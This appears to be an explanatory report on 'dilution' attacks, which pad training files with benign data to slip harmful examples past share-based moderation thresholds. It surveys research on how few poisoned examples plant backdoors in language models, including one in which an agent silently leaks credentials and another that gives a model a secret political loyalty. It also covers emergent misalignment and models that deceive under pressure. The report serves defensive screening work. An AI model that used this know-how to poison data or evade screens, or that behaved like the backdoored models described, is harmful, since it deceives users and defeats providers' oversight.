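# Dilution attacks on threshold-based moderation of training and prompt data

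## What are dilution attacks, and which moderation thresholds do they target?

A dilution attack is an attempt to get harmful content past a moderation system by mixing it with benign content. It targets systems that judge a collection as a whole, such as a file of training examples or a week of requests from one account, and act only when enough of it looks bad. If the threshold is a percentage, anyone who can add benign items can lower that percentage without removing any harmful ones.

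Dilution attacks matter most when they target training data, because a harmful training example changes the model itself and therefore the answers it gives other people. A harmful message that gets past a chat filter does its damage only once. An attacker can also succeed with few training examples. Researchers have planted a simple hidden behaviour in a model using as few as 250 documents among the millions in its training data.

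### How data reaches a model

A large language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text and trains the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. According to Microsoft, GPT-4 was trained on publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed by OpenAI, the model's developer.

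Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data. Each example is typically a prompt paired with the answer the developer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make answers of that kind more likely. Microsoft's customer guide uses the example of an accurate but sarcastic chatbot, with a sample file that pairs plain questions about oceans and planets with correct but sarcastic answers. A model trained on enough of these pairs should also be sarcastic when answering questions that aren't in the file. Customers pay for this generalisation, which is also why a harmful file can do more than teach a model to repeat its contents.

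Microsoft and OpenAI both require at least 10 examples for a fine-tuning job. Microsoft warns customers that so few won't noticeably influence the model's responses, and recommends hundreds. That advice is sound for teaching a skill, but undoing safety training has taken far fewer examples. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes experiments in which ten explicitly harmful examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. These models are old and newer ones may be harder to change, but the result shows why a screen can't ignore a few harmful examples.

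Data poisoning means planting training examples to change what a model learns. A poisoned example may look harmless on its own. "Harmful example" is a broader term for any training item or prompt that a screen should keep out, including those nobody planted, such as an abusive comment that a web crawler picked up by accident.

Some poisoning attacks try to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs but insert a security hole when the request contains a certain odd phrase. Someone who tests the model without knowing the phrase will most likely see nothing wrong, so the training data may be the best place to look for backdoors.

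Different kinds of people can get data into this process. Anyone who publishes a web page may be contributing to pretraining. Contractors write and grade answers for fine-tuning, customers of fine-tuning services upload their own files, and ordinary users contribute whenever a company trains on their conversations.

A fine-tuning customer controls the whole file, including the benign part, and the provider screens it to stop that customer from building a harmful model. With web text or contractors' work, the likely victim is the company doing the training, and the attacker controls only a small fraction of the data. This attacker doesn't need to add benign items, because other people's contributions already dilute the harmful ones.

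### Three kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for at least three different rules, and dilution doesn't affect them all in the same way.

The simplest threshold is a cut-off on a single item's score. A detector scores a prompt, answer or training example for violence, hate or another category, and flags it if the score is too high. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API, which lets developers check text this way. Microsoft runs a comparable filter over each prompt and output on its own service, with four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high.

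A second kind of rule accepts or rejects a whole file based on how many of its items are flagged. A share limit compares the flagged fraction with a set value, usually written *p*\*, while a count limit rejects the file at a set number of harmful items, whatever the file's size.

The third kind of threshold applies to flagged activity over time, usually for one account. For instance, OpenAI warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests and then withdraws their access, usually after seven days. This limit, like the limit on a collection, can be a share or a count.

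An example shows which thresholds dilution affects. The same 10 harmful items appear first among 100 items and then among 400. The example assumes a perfect detector that flags only those 10, and its threshold values are invented.

| Rule | 10 harmful among 100 | 10 harmful among 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Item cut-off: remove each flagged item | Removes 10 | Removes 10 |
| Share limit: reject a file if more than 5% is flagged | 10%, rejects | 2.5%, accepts all 400 |
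| Count limit: reject a file with 5 or more harmful items | Rejects | Rejects |
| Limit over time: suspend an account if more than 5% of a week's requests are flagged | 10%, suspends | 2.5%, does nothing |

Dilution doesn't affect the item cut-off, because an item's score doesn't depend on the other items. The detector found all ten harmful examples, but the share limit still let them into training. Dilution also defeats the account rule, because both rules use a share, which an attacker can lower by enlarging the total. It doesn't defeat the count limit, and it wouldn't defeat an account rule that counted flagged requests. So a rule about a collection or a period of time is vulnerable to dilution only if it uses a share.

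Moderation systems may tolerate some flagged items partly because detectors make mistakes and partly because some honest customers need unpleasant data. One developer who wrote to Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, was building a classifier that had to learn to sort the flagged lines. Another, Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, had film and television dialogue in the file. Rejecting every file with a single flag would turn such people away. Limiting the share of flagged items seems a reasonable compromise because it allows more errors in larger files, but an attacker can use that extra room too.

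A provider may combine a severity cut-off for each item with a measure of the share of items that exceed it. Microsoft's safety evaluation tools do this with a "defect rate", the percentage of items in a test dataset that exceed a chosen severity. A second threshold can then set the highest acceptable defect rate. Even with a stricter severity cut-off, an attacker can still lower the defect rate by adding harmless items.

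### What the providers disclose

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's check on training files comes from its rejection message, which developers have repeatedly pasted into the company's forum. In one thread, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who wanted to classify political discourse was told that the file either contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempted to create model outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests that the company tolerates some, but the rule could be a share limit, a count limit or something more elaborate. The second half of the message also leaves open the possibility of a rejection that has nothing to do with quantity. Another developer in the thread asked whether any violating examples were acceptable or whether there was a threshold. The academic had already posted a reply from OpenAI's support staff,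 who advised reviewing the data, removing problem content and checking the rest with the Moderation API, but gave no number.

Developers have tried to work out the rule, with little success. One found 17 flagged examples among 900, removed them, and got the same rejection. Another reported that OpenAI had accepted a file containing examples that the Moderation API flagged. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer who had checked every line asked whether OpenAI was adding up risk across all the samples and comparing the sum with a hidden threshold. That is a guess, and the same reports fit a simpler explanation, that OpenAI uses a different or stricter detector for training files than the one it offers to the public.

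The rule also seems to vary by model. The developer who started *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that a file OpenAI accepted for GPT-3.5 failed for GPT-4.1 and all the GPT-4o models. None of these reports comes from a controlled test, and people whose files were accepted have little reason to post. But the reports do show that a file can pass the public tool and still fail the private check. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell whether dilution would work against that check.

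OpenAI discloses more about its checks after training. According to its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI assesses the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a predefined pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if "too many evaluated examples" in a category fail. It tells the customer which categories failed, but doesn't give the thresholds in the guide.

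This second check can catch what the first one missed. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, a developer reported that their data raised no flag before training, but OpenAI then refused to release the model. The data consisted of pairs of preferred and non-preferred answers, all AI-generated, and the developer saw nothing wrong with it. Results can also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer retrained on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings, and the model failed. Someone replied that the cause was an issue OpenAI had since fixed with an update.

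Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar pair of checks. Before training, Microsoft evaluates the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if it detects harmful content "above the specified severity level". Read literally, this is an item cut-off with no tolerance, so a single line above that level fails the file and padding doesn't help. An error message that Ayala received makes this reading a little less certain, because it gave the reason as "violence (70)", and the 70 could be a number of lines or some kind of score. Microsoft's detector also differs from OpenAI's. Cohen removed everything that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, and Microsoft still rejected the file for violence.

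After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and withholds it if harmful output exceeds "an acceptable rate". Customers can't change the thresholds, and the service stores only whether the model is deployable. The page describing these checks covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so details may have changed for later models. Microsoft still requires safety checks. According to its current guide, a customer who pauses a training job can deploy the partly trained model only after safety evaluations are complete.

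Tests on the finished model are harder to dilute than a check of the training file. The provider chooses the test prompts, so padding the training data doesn't increase the denominator of the test score, though the benign data may still change what the model learns. The main weakness of these tests is backdoors, because a backdoored model will probably behave well when the test prompts lack the trigger.

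One defense is to examine the training data and the model together. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that can inspect training examples and question the model before and after fine-tuning. In one transcript, the agent worked out a hidden pattern in the data from only three examples. It then asked both models the same disguised question, and only the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer. The researchers tested the agent on eight published attacks and a set of benign jobs, using a cut-off to turn its risk score into a verdict. This is still a threshold on a whole job, but adding benign examples doesn't automatically lower the risk score the way it lowers the percentage of harmful examples.

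Other companies disclose less. When a customer fine-tunes an Anthropic model on Amazon Bedrock, the service can stop the job and report that automated tests have flagged material potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* advises these customers to make sure their data complies with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the problem persists, but it doesn't specify how much flagged material the tests allow.

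### Where screening still matters

This problem will soon shrink for OpenAI because the company is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, a plan it announced in early May 2026, as reported by Tessl, a company that makes tools for software developers. New organisations lost access first, followed by customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an email from OpenAI that a developer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models that customers have already trained will stay in service until OpenAI retires their base models, so models trained on data that got past the file check may remain in use for some time.

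Elsewhere the business is growing. Microsoft (2026) announced three additions to its fine-tuning service in April. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service, which lets customers train models on their own data, launched with 14 models and added more than 20 over the next year, according to *One Year of Tinker* (2026). The largest have about a trillion parameters. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises training for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, with the customer writing the training program. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and train them on rented computers. A provider's screen can therefore keep misuse of these models off its own service, but it can't stop a determined customer from making a harmful version elsewhere.

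A company that trains its own models screens data for a different reason, to protect itself from its suppliers. It also has more freedom than a provider checking a customer's upload. It can remove a suspicious item and keep the rest, trace a bad batch to the contractor who delivered it, or pay someone to read a sample by hand. But if it accepts any delivery with a low enough flagged fraction, it is using a share limit, and a contractor can dilute a delivery just as a customer can dilute a file.

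For web corpora, a limit on the overall share of poisoned pages is close to useless. A few hundred poisoned pages among a billion make up less than 0.0001% of the data, far below the false-positive rate of any realistic detector. Whether so few pages can harm a model depends particularly on whether their effect is determined by their number or by their share of the data.

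## How many poisoned examples does it take to change a model?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's pretraining data. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, for example, the figure was 0.1%. For a large model, even 0.1% is a lot of text. Under Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb, a model is trained on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (or weight). A model with 13 billion parameters is therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, poisoning would get harder as models grew.

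Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the percentage of poisoned documents always rose with their number, and they couldn't tell which one mattered. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the poisoned documents and the clean text separately. They found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and that 250 were enough for every model they tried.

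### The 72-model experiment

The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model size and dataset size, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They trained each configuration with three different random seeds, producing 72 models.

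The poisoned documents contained a simple backdoor that trained the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour isn't very alarming, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because a model without safety training will often continue a harmful text anyway.

The team measured success by having each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so random text scores far higher than ordinary prose. The researchers considered an increase of 50 enough to show noticeable damage.

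The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked at least as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. In Anthropic's charts, the 600-million-parameter model ended with an increase of about 240, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500.

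One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which happens to cancel out the effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data test this because they change the amount of clean text without changing the model. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all three datasets, even though the largest dataset was four times the size of the smallest. Adding clean text seems to have had little effect on how many poisoned documents were needed, at least over that range.

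The effective count, written *D*₀, is the smallest number of poisoned examples shown to produce a given change in a given training setting. Here it is 250. The minimum may well be lower, because the team tested no counts between 100 and 250, and the larger models that eventually learned the backdoor began to show it after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Someone designing a screen should therefore not assume that counts below *D*₀ are safe.

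### Why might the number matter more than the share?

Training 72 models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Souly and colleagues tested other mixtures by resuming the pretraining of an existing model from its halfway point. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had released many intermediate versions. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

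The team varied how many batches contained poisoned examples and what fraction of each of those batches was poisoned. Overall, poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, although the models trained on a lower share of poison had read far more clean text by then.

The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they filled half of a batch than when they filled a tenth. The researchers suggest that this is because of gradient steps, the adjustments training makes to the model's weights once per batch. Fifty poisoned examples in a single batch contribute to one step, while the same fifty spread over fifty batches contribute to fifty steps, each building on the last. If a model needs a certain number of these steps to learn the backdoor, it will need more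 poisoned examples when they are packed into fewer batches.

This hypothesis fits the pretraining result. A few hundred documents scattered among many millions will mostly land in different batches, so the number of poisoned steps is almost the same as the number of poisoned documents. Adding clean text puts more clean steps between the poisoned ones but doesn't reduce the number of poisoned steps.

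The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, though. In another test, the researchers trained Pythia on batches of only poisoned examples, and the backdoor worked well after four steps. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so the model had seen about 4,000 poisoned examples. Putting more poisoned examples in each step evidently helps somewhat, even if it uses them inefficiently. Souly and colleagues present the step-count explanation as something to investigate further.

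The team started the same test from three versions of Pythia, already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was the same, all three learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches.

### Does the same hold for fine-tuning?

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The training files combined ordinary instructions with poisoned examples and an equal number of correct refusals. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One model, trained on a file of 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and still refused when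 the trigger was absent.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, including a version with the switch to German. With files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest file and less than 0.1% of the largest. Even with a detector that recognised every poisoned example, a 1% limit on their share would reject the smallest file and accept the largest.

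The researchers also searched for a formula to describe these results. With *N* for the number of examples in the file and *D* for the number of poisoned ones, they arrived at:

success rate ≈ (2/N)^(0.9^D)

With no poisoned examples, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/*N*, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100%. File size matters much less. According to the formula, a file 100 times as large needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples to reach the same 80% success rate.

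The formula is only a rough guide. It gives 32 as the number of poisoned examples needed in a file of 1,000, but the experiments needed at least 50, perhaps because the published coefficients are rounded. The researchers also warn that other formulas could fit the data as well. The formula is useful for its general shape, in which the number needed grows extremely slowly with the size of the file.

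The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on how the model is trained. On GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest setting. A provider that lets customers choose the learning rate therefore can't rely on a single count, even for one model and one behaviour.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) may be the clearest test of whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters more. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to act as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made it send the user's credentials to an attacker when the system date fell in a chosen year, without mentioning this in its reply. Across 161 training runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the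 number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the behavior, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. It showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data, and the other experiments show that a tiny share can be enough.

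Near the boundary, the outcome depends heavily on the random seed. Four runs with the same data mixture but different seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses, the usual measure of how well a model has fitted its data, were almost identical. There is therefore no sharp threshold for how many poisoned examples are enough, and someone watching the training loss couldn't have told which runs had gone wrong.

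### Different behaviours need different numbers

The Stanford policy brief describes experiments in which ten openly harmful examples were enough to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The hidden command in SilentCall took at least 750 examples. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and methods, but the number of examples needed clearly depends heavily on the behaviour being trained.

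*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 benign examples and just 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model mention something the attacker had chosen, such as a particular year or country, whenever it wrote a certain kind of text. The task itself served as the trigger, so the attack used no secret phrase. In the main test, the task was to write a poem from a title.

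The average success rate was 38.8% across all models and versions of the attack. With the version that worked best against each model, the rate exceeded 70% for every model but one, and the highest was 91.5%. The average also varied by task, falling to 22% and 12% on two story-writing tasks. On unrelated tasks, the chosen content appeared less than 0.5% of the time on average, so an ordinary test of the model would probably miss it.

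In one version, these models learned a general rule about which years to mention, rather than just memorising ten answers. The poisoned examples mentioned seven different years from a list of 56, but the trained models used an average of 39 years from the list, and 82% of the different years they produced had never appeared in the poisoned data. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the few names they had seen, and the attack was much weaker.

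Model size made almost no difference, but the training method mattered a lot. Sun and colleagues mainly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. Its average success rate was 43.1%, compared with 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They think the poisoned signal keeps more influence when training adjusts fewer weights. They also used different learning rates for the two methods, which may explain part of the gap.

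Ten examples is also a slightly misleading number, because the models were trained on each poisoned example six times. Examples that mentioned the chosen content several times were about twice as effective as those that mentioned it once. This suggests that some harmful items have more effect than others, but a count limit treats them all as equal.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) compared a simple behaviour with a complex one under similar training conditions. The simple one was an ordinary backdoor, in which a 7-billion-parameter model answered a fixed trigger with a fixed sentence praising a politician. The model suddenly learned this between 640 and 832 training samples, and by 896 it gave that sentence in response to every triggered prompt. These figures count samples seen during training, so they don't give an exact number of distinct poisoned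 examples.

The complex behaviour was a secret loyalty. The model was meant to encourage extreme acts that would benefit the politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined towards such acts, and to refuse when a similar user favoured someone else. The behaviour had no fixed trigger phrase or response. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on a file of about 60,000 conversations. The loyalty then appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations at every size.

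The loyalty file has 60,000 examples, almost 100 times as many as for the backdoor, but that isn't a measured minimum. The researchers didn't look for the smallest file that would work, and this one includes many conversations in which the model correctly refuses. They attribute the large gap to the complexity of the behaviour, which seems plausible, since a model has to see many varied situations to learn when a loyalty should apply.

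Diluting the poisoned data had little effect even on this complex behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models in which poisoned data made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total. Each model saw about 48,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the test conversations, respectively, and these differences are within the margin of error.

### Studies that report only a share

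Much of the research on preference data reports percentages rather than counts. In preference training, each item contains two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to favour the one marked as better. An attacker can poison an item by marking the wrong answer as better. *GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors in this kind of training, summarises earlier attacks that succeeded with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. PoisonBench, a set of tests for the same problem, found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and its effect, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025).

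In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models recommended dangerous drug combinations and unnecessary scans more often, and COVID-19 vaccination less often, as the percentage of poisoned examples rose. But their scores on standard medical exams hardly changed.

None of this shows that the percentage is the cause. In a dataset of fixed size, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 2% also doubles the number of poisoned examples, so either could explain the result. To separate them, researchers have to add clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, as Souly and colleagues did.

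Models trained on preference data can also learn the poisoned examples without reliably learning the behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes preference training of two models in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The models preferred the attacker's answer in 6.5% and 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before training, and in about 99% afterwards. Yet they produced the attacker's kind of answer much less reliably on new prompts. This may be because preference training teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write the higher-ranked answer.

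### Damage that does depend on the share

A backdoor affects a few special inputs, but poisoned data can also make a model slightly worse at everything. For this general damage, the poisoned share of the training data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured it in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added gibberish or unexpected French answers to the pretraining text, then compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and training time. They tested the models only on clean text and didn't report how well any backdoor worked.

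Their measure, Δ, is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. If the clean model scores 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 5%. They found that it roughly follows a power law, where ε is the share of poisoned tokens:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage grows with the share. Doubling the share doubles the damage if *a* is 1 and quadruples it if *a* is 2. Both *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

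Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent should be 2 under fairly ordinary mathematical assumptions. A fully trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where the loss is almost flat. A small share ε of poison moves the model away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of the distance. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, so at least one of those assumptions must fail for real models.

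They think that rare but important examples are responsible. They built a simplified mathematical model to study this, in which each training example provides information about only one of many features. When data is plentiful, every feature has many clean examples, which dilute the few poisoned ones. When data is scarce, a feature may have only a handful of clean examples, so a single poisoned one can distort it badly. For one typical choice of settings, the exponent is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data. Cutting the share of poison to a hundredth then reduces the damage a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. They have proved this for the simplified model, but the link to real language models is still a hypothesis.

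This doesn't contradict the finding that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples, because the two kinds of damage affect different inputs. General quality depends on predictions that the model also learns from clean text, so every additional clean document helps to correct the errors. But a trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so another million clean documents do little to make the model unlearn its response to it. In the simplified model, a trigger is like a feature with no clean examples.

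Suppose a training set contains 250 poisoned documents and the developer increases the clean text tenfold. The share of poison falls to a tenth of its earlier level, and if the exponent is 1, the general damage does too. But the backdoor stays about as strong as before, so a developer who checked only the model's overall quality would wrongly conclude that dilution had worked.

A limit on the share of bad data can therefore be a reasonable way to protect general quality. But the power law shouldn't be used to estimate the damage from a tiny share such as 0.00016%, because Halder and colleagues used much larger shares than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the relation may not hold for very small ones.

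### Effective counts and their limits

The table gives the numbers for the main experiments. "M" and "B" stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Setting | Behaviour | Number of examples | Share of the data | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 poisoned documents; 100 failed | 0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens | 600M to 13B |
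| Fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues | German after a trigger | 50 to 90 poisoned | 5–9% of 1,000 examples; 0.05–0.09% of 100,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, size undisclosed |
| Fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues | Chosen content in one kind of text | 10 poisoned, each seen six times | About 1% | 2B to 32B |
| Fine-tuning an agent, Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden command that leaks credentials | At least 750 poisoned; common from about 1,000 | No steady relation with success | 4B |
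| Fine-tuning, Lamerton and Roger | Fixed sentence after a trigger | 640 to 832 training samples seen | — | 7B |
| Fine-tuning, Lamerton and Roger | Secret loyalty to a politician | About 60,000, including refusals; minimum unknown | About 65%; 3–12.5% in diluted runs | 1.5B to 32B |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. A pretraining document in the first row is about 1,680 tokens long, while the poisoned examples in PoisonForge average about 300. The studies also define success differently. Pallakonda and colleagues required a 90% success rate, while Sun and colleagues reported whatever rate ten examples produced. A designer has to decide which behaviours a screen should prevent before choosing the number of harmful examples it must catch, because a screen that reliably detects 250 may be useless against an attack that needs ten.

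Most of these behaviours are simple responses to a single cue, such as writing gibberish or switching to German. Researchers chose them partly because they are easy to measure. Anthropic cautions that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety measures. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that it often does, but none of these studies shows that a few hundred web pages can give a model a secret loyalty.

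The models tested are also fairly small. The largest in the pretraining result has 13 billion parameters, while the open models that customers can now fine-tune have up to about a trillion. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant over a twentyfold range of model sizes, which is a good reason to expect it not to grow in proportion to the data. It is weaker evidence about the exact number for a model almost 80 times larger.

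Finally, a backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive later training. Souly and colleagues didn't test their main pretraining attack against realistic safety training, and in smaller experiments they found that further training could weaken or remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that, in models of three sizes, a later round of clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.5% of a fine-tuning dataset.

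But later training doesn't always weaken a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows models through pretraining and three further stages of training. In one set of tests, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter model showed the planted behaviour on 1.1% of triggered prompts after pretraining, 16.2% after fine-tuning and 12.5% after the last stage. These are averages of three runs that differed widely, and another kind of poison in the same tests had almost no effect. Still, a developer who tests for a backdoor only right after pretraining could miss one that becomes active later.

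## Does adding benign examples weaken the harmful ones?

Adding benign data can have at least four effects. It can weaken the harmful examples, make no difference to them, confine their effect to certain prompts, or make them stronger. The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues are the main example of no difference. Strengthening is the most surprising outcome, and the main evidence for it dates from November. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that did nothing by themselves but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean data.

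The results differ partly because the experiments are designed differently. Some researchers keep the harmful examples and add benign ones, as someone diluting a file would. Others keep the file the same size and replace harmful examples with benign ones, which lowers both the number of harmful examples and their share of the file. The results also depend on whether the harmful examples have a recognisable feature that the benign ones lack, such as a name or a topic, and whether the test prompts contain it.

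### When benign data weakens the effect

Research on subliminal learning provides one clear case of weakening. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model that started as a copy of the same model picks up the trait by training on those lists. According to Clarke and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that the transfer nearly stopped when 25% of the data came from a teacher without the trait. The unbiased data probably counteracted the trait by training the student in the opposite direction on the same task. Three-quarters of the data still came from the biased teacher, and such a small reduction probably wouldn't explain the result by itself.

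An older result on preference data is harder to interpret. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied preference training in which a reward model first learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and a chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The simulated attacker added a secret word to some harmful prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better.

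Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 200, was enough to corrupt the reward model. The reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. But the final chat model learned the backdoor only when the poisoned share reached about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons.

The dataset size was fixed, so this threshold could be a number of poisoned examples rather than a share of the dataset. Rando and Tramèr offer one piece of evidence that it is a share. Two rounds of training with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one round with 5%, although the model was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. This isn't conclusive, because a model may learn less from one example repeated twice than from two different ones.

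Several groups have also varied the share of bad data in experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data causes much broader misbehaviour. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may also start praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect answers. Misbehaviour on unrelated questions appeared when 25% of the examples gave subtly wrong health advice, whereas with insecure code it took 75%.

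Wang and colleagues also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When 5% of the training examples were bad and the rest were benign, the model still scored 0% on the misbehaviour test, but this feature's activity rose substantially.

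Benign data can also repair a model after harmful training. The same team took a model that had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and gave it 35 more training steps with four examples of secure code in each. This reduced its misbehaviour score to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences that a fine-tuning provider could use. Mixing in general instruction data gave the best results overall, provided they selected examples to which an aligned model assigned high probability and a misaligned model didn't. But in a test on GPT-4.1 reported in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), examples of a model reporting on itself generally worked better than ordinary benign examples, which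 the researchers added at fractions from 1% to 33%. That comparison used only the default system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message), so it would have missed misbehaviour that needs a special cue.

### When a small share still does damage

In other experiments, benign data gave much less protection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models trained only on bad advice with models that also received unrelated chat data. The misbehaviour persisted, though the chat data slightly reduced it for some kinds of advice. The amount of misbehaviour depended much more on whether the advice was financial or medical than on whether it was diluted.

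Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added wrong medical answers to ordinary instruction data and tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When 1% of the data was bad, honesty scores fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the original models.

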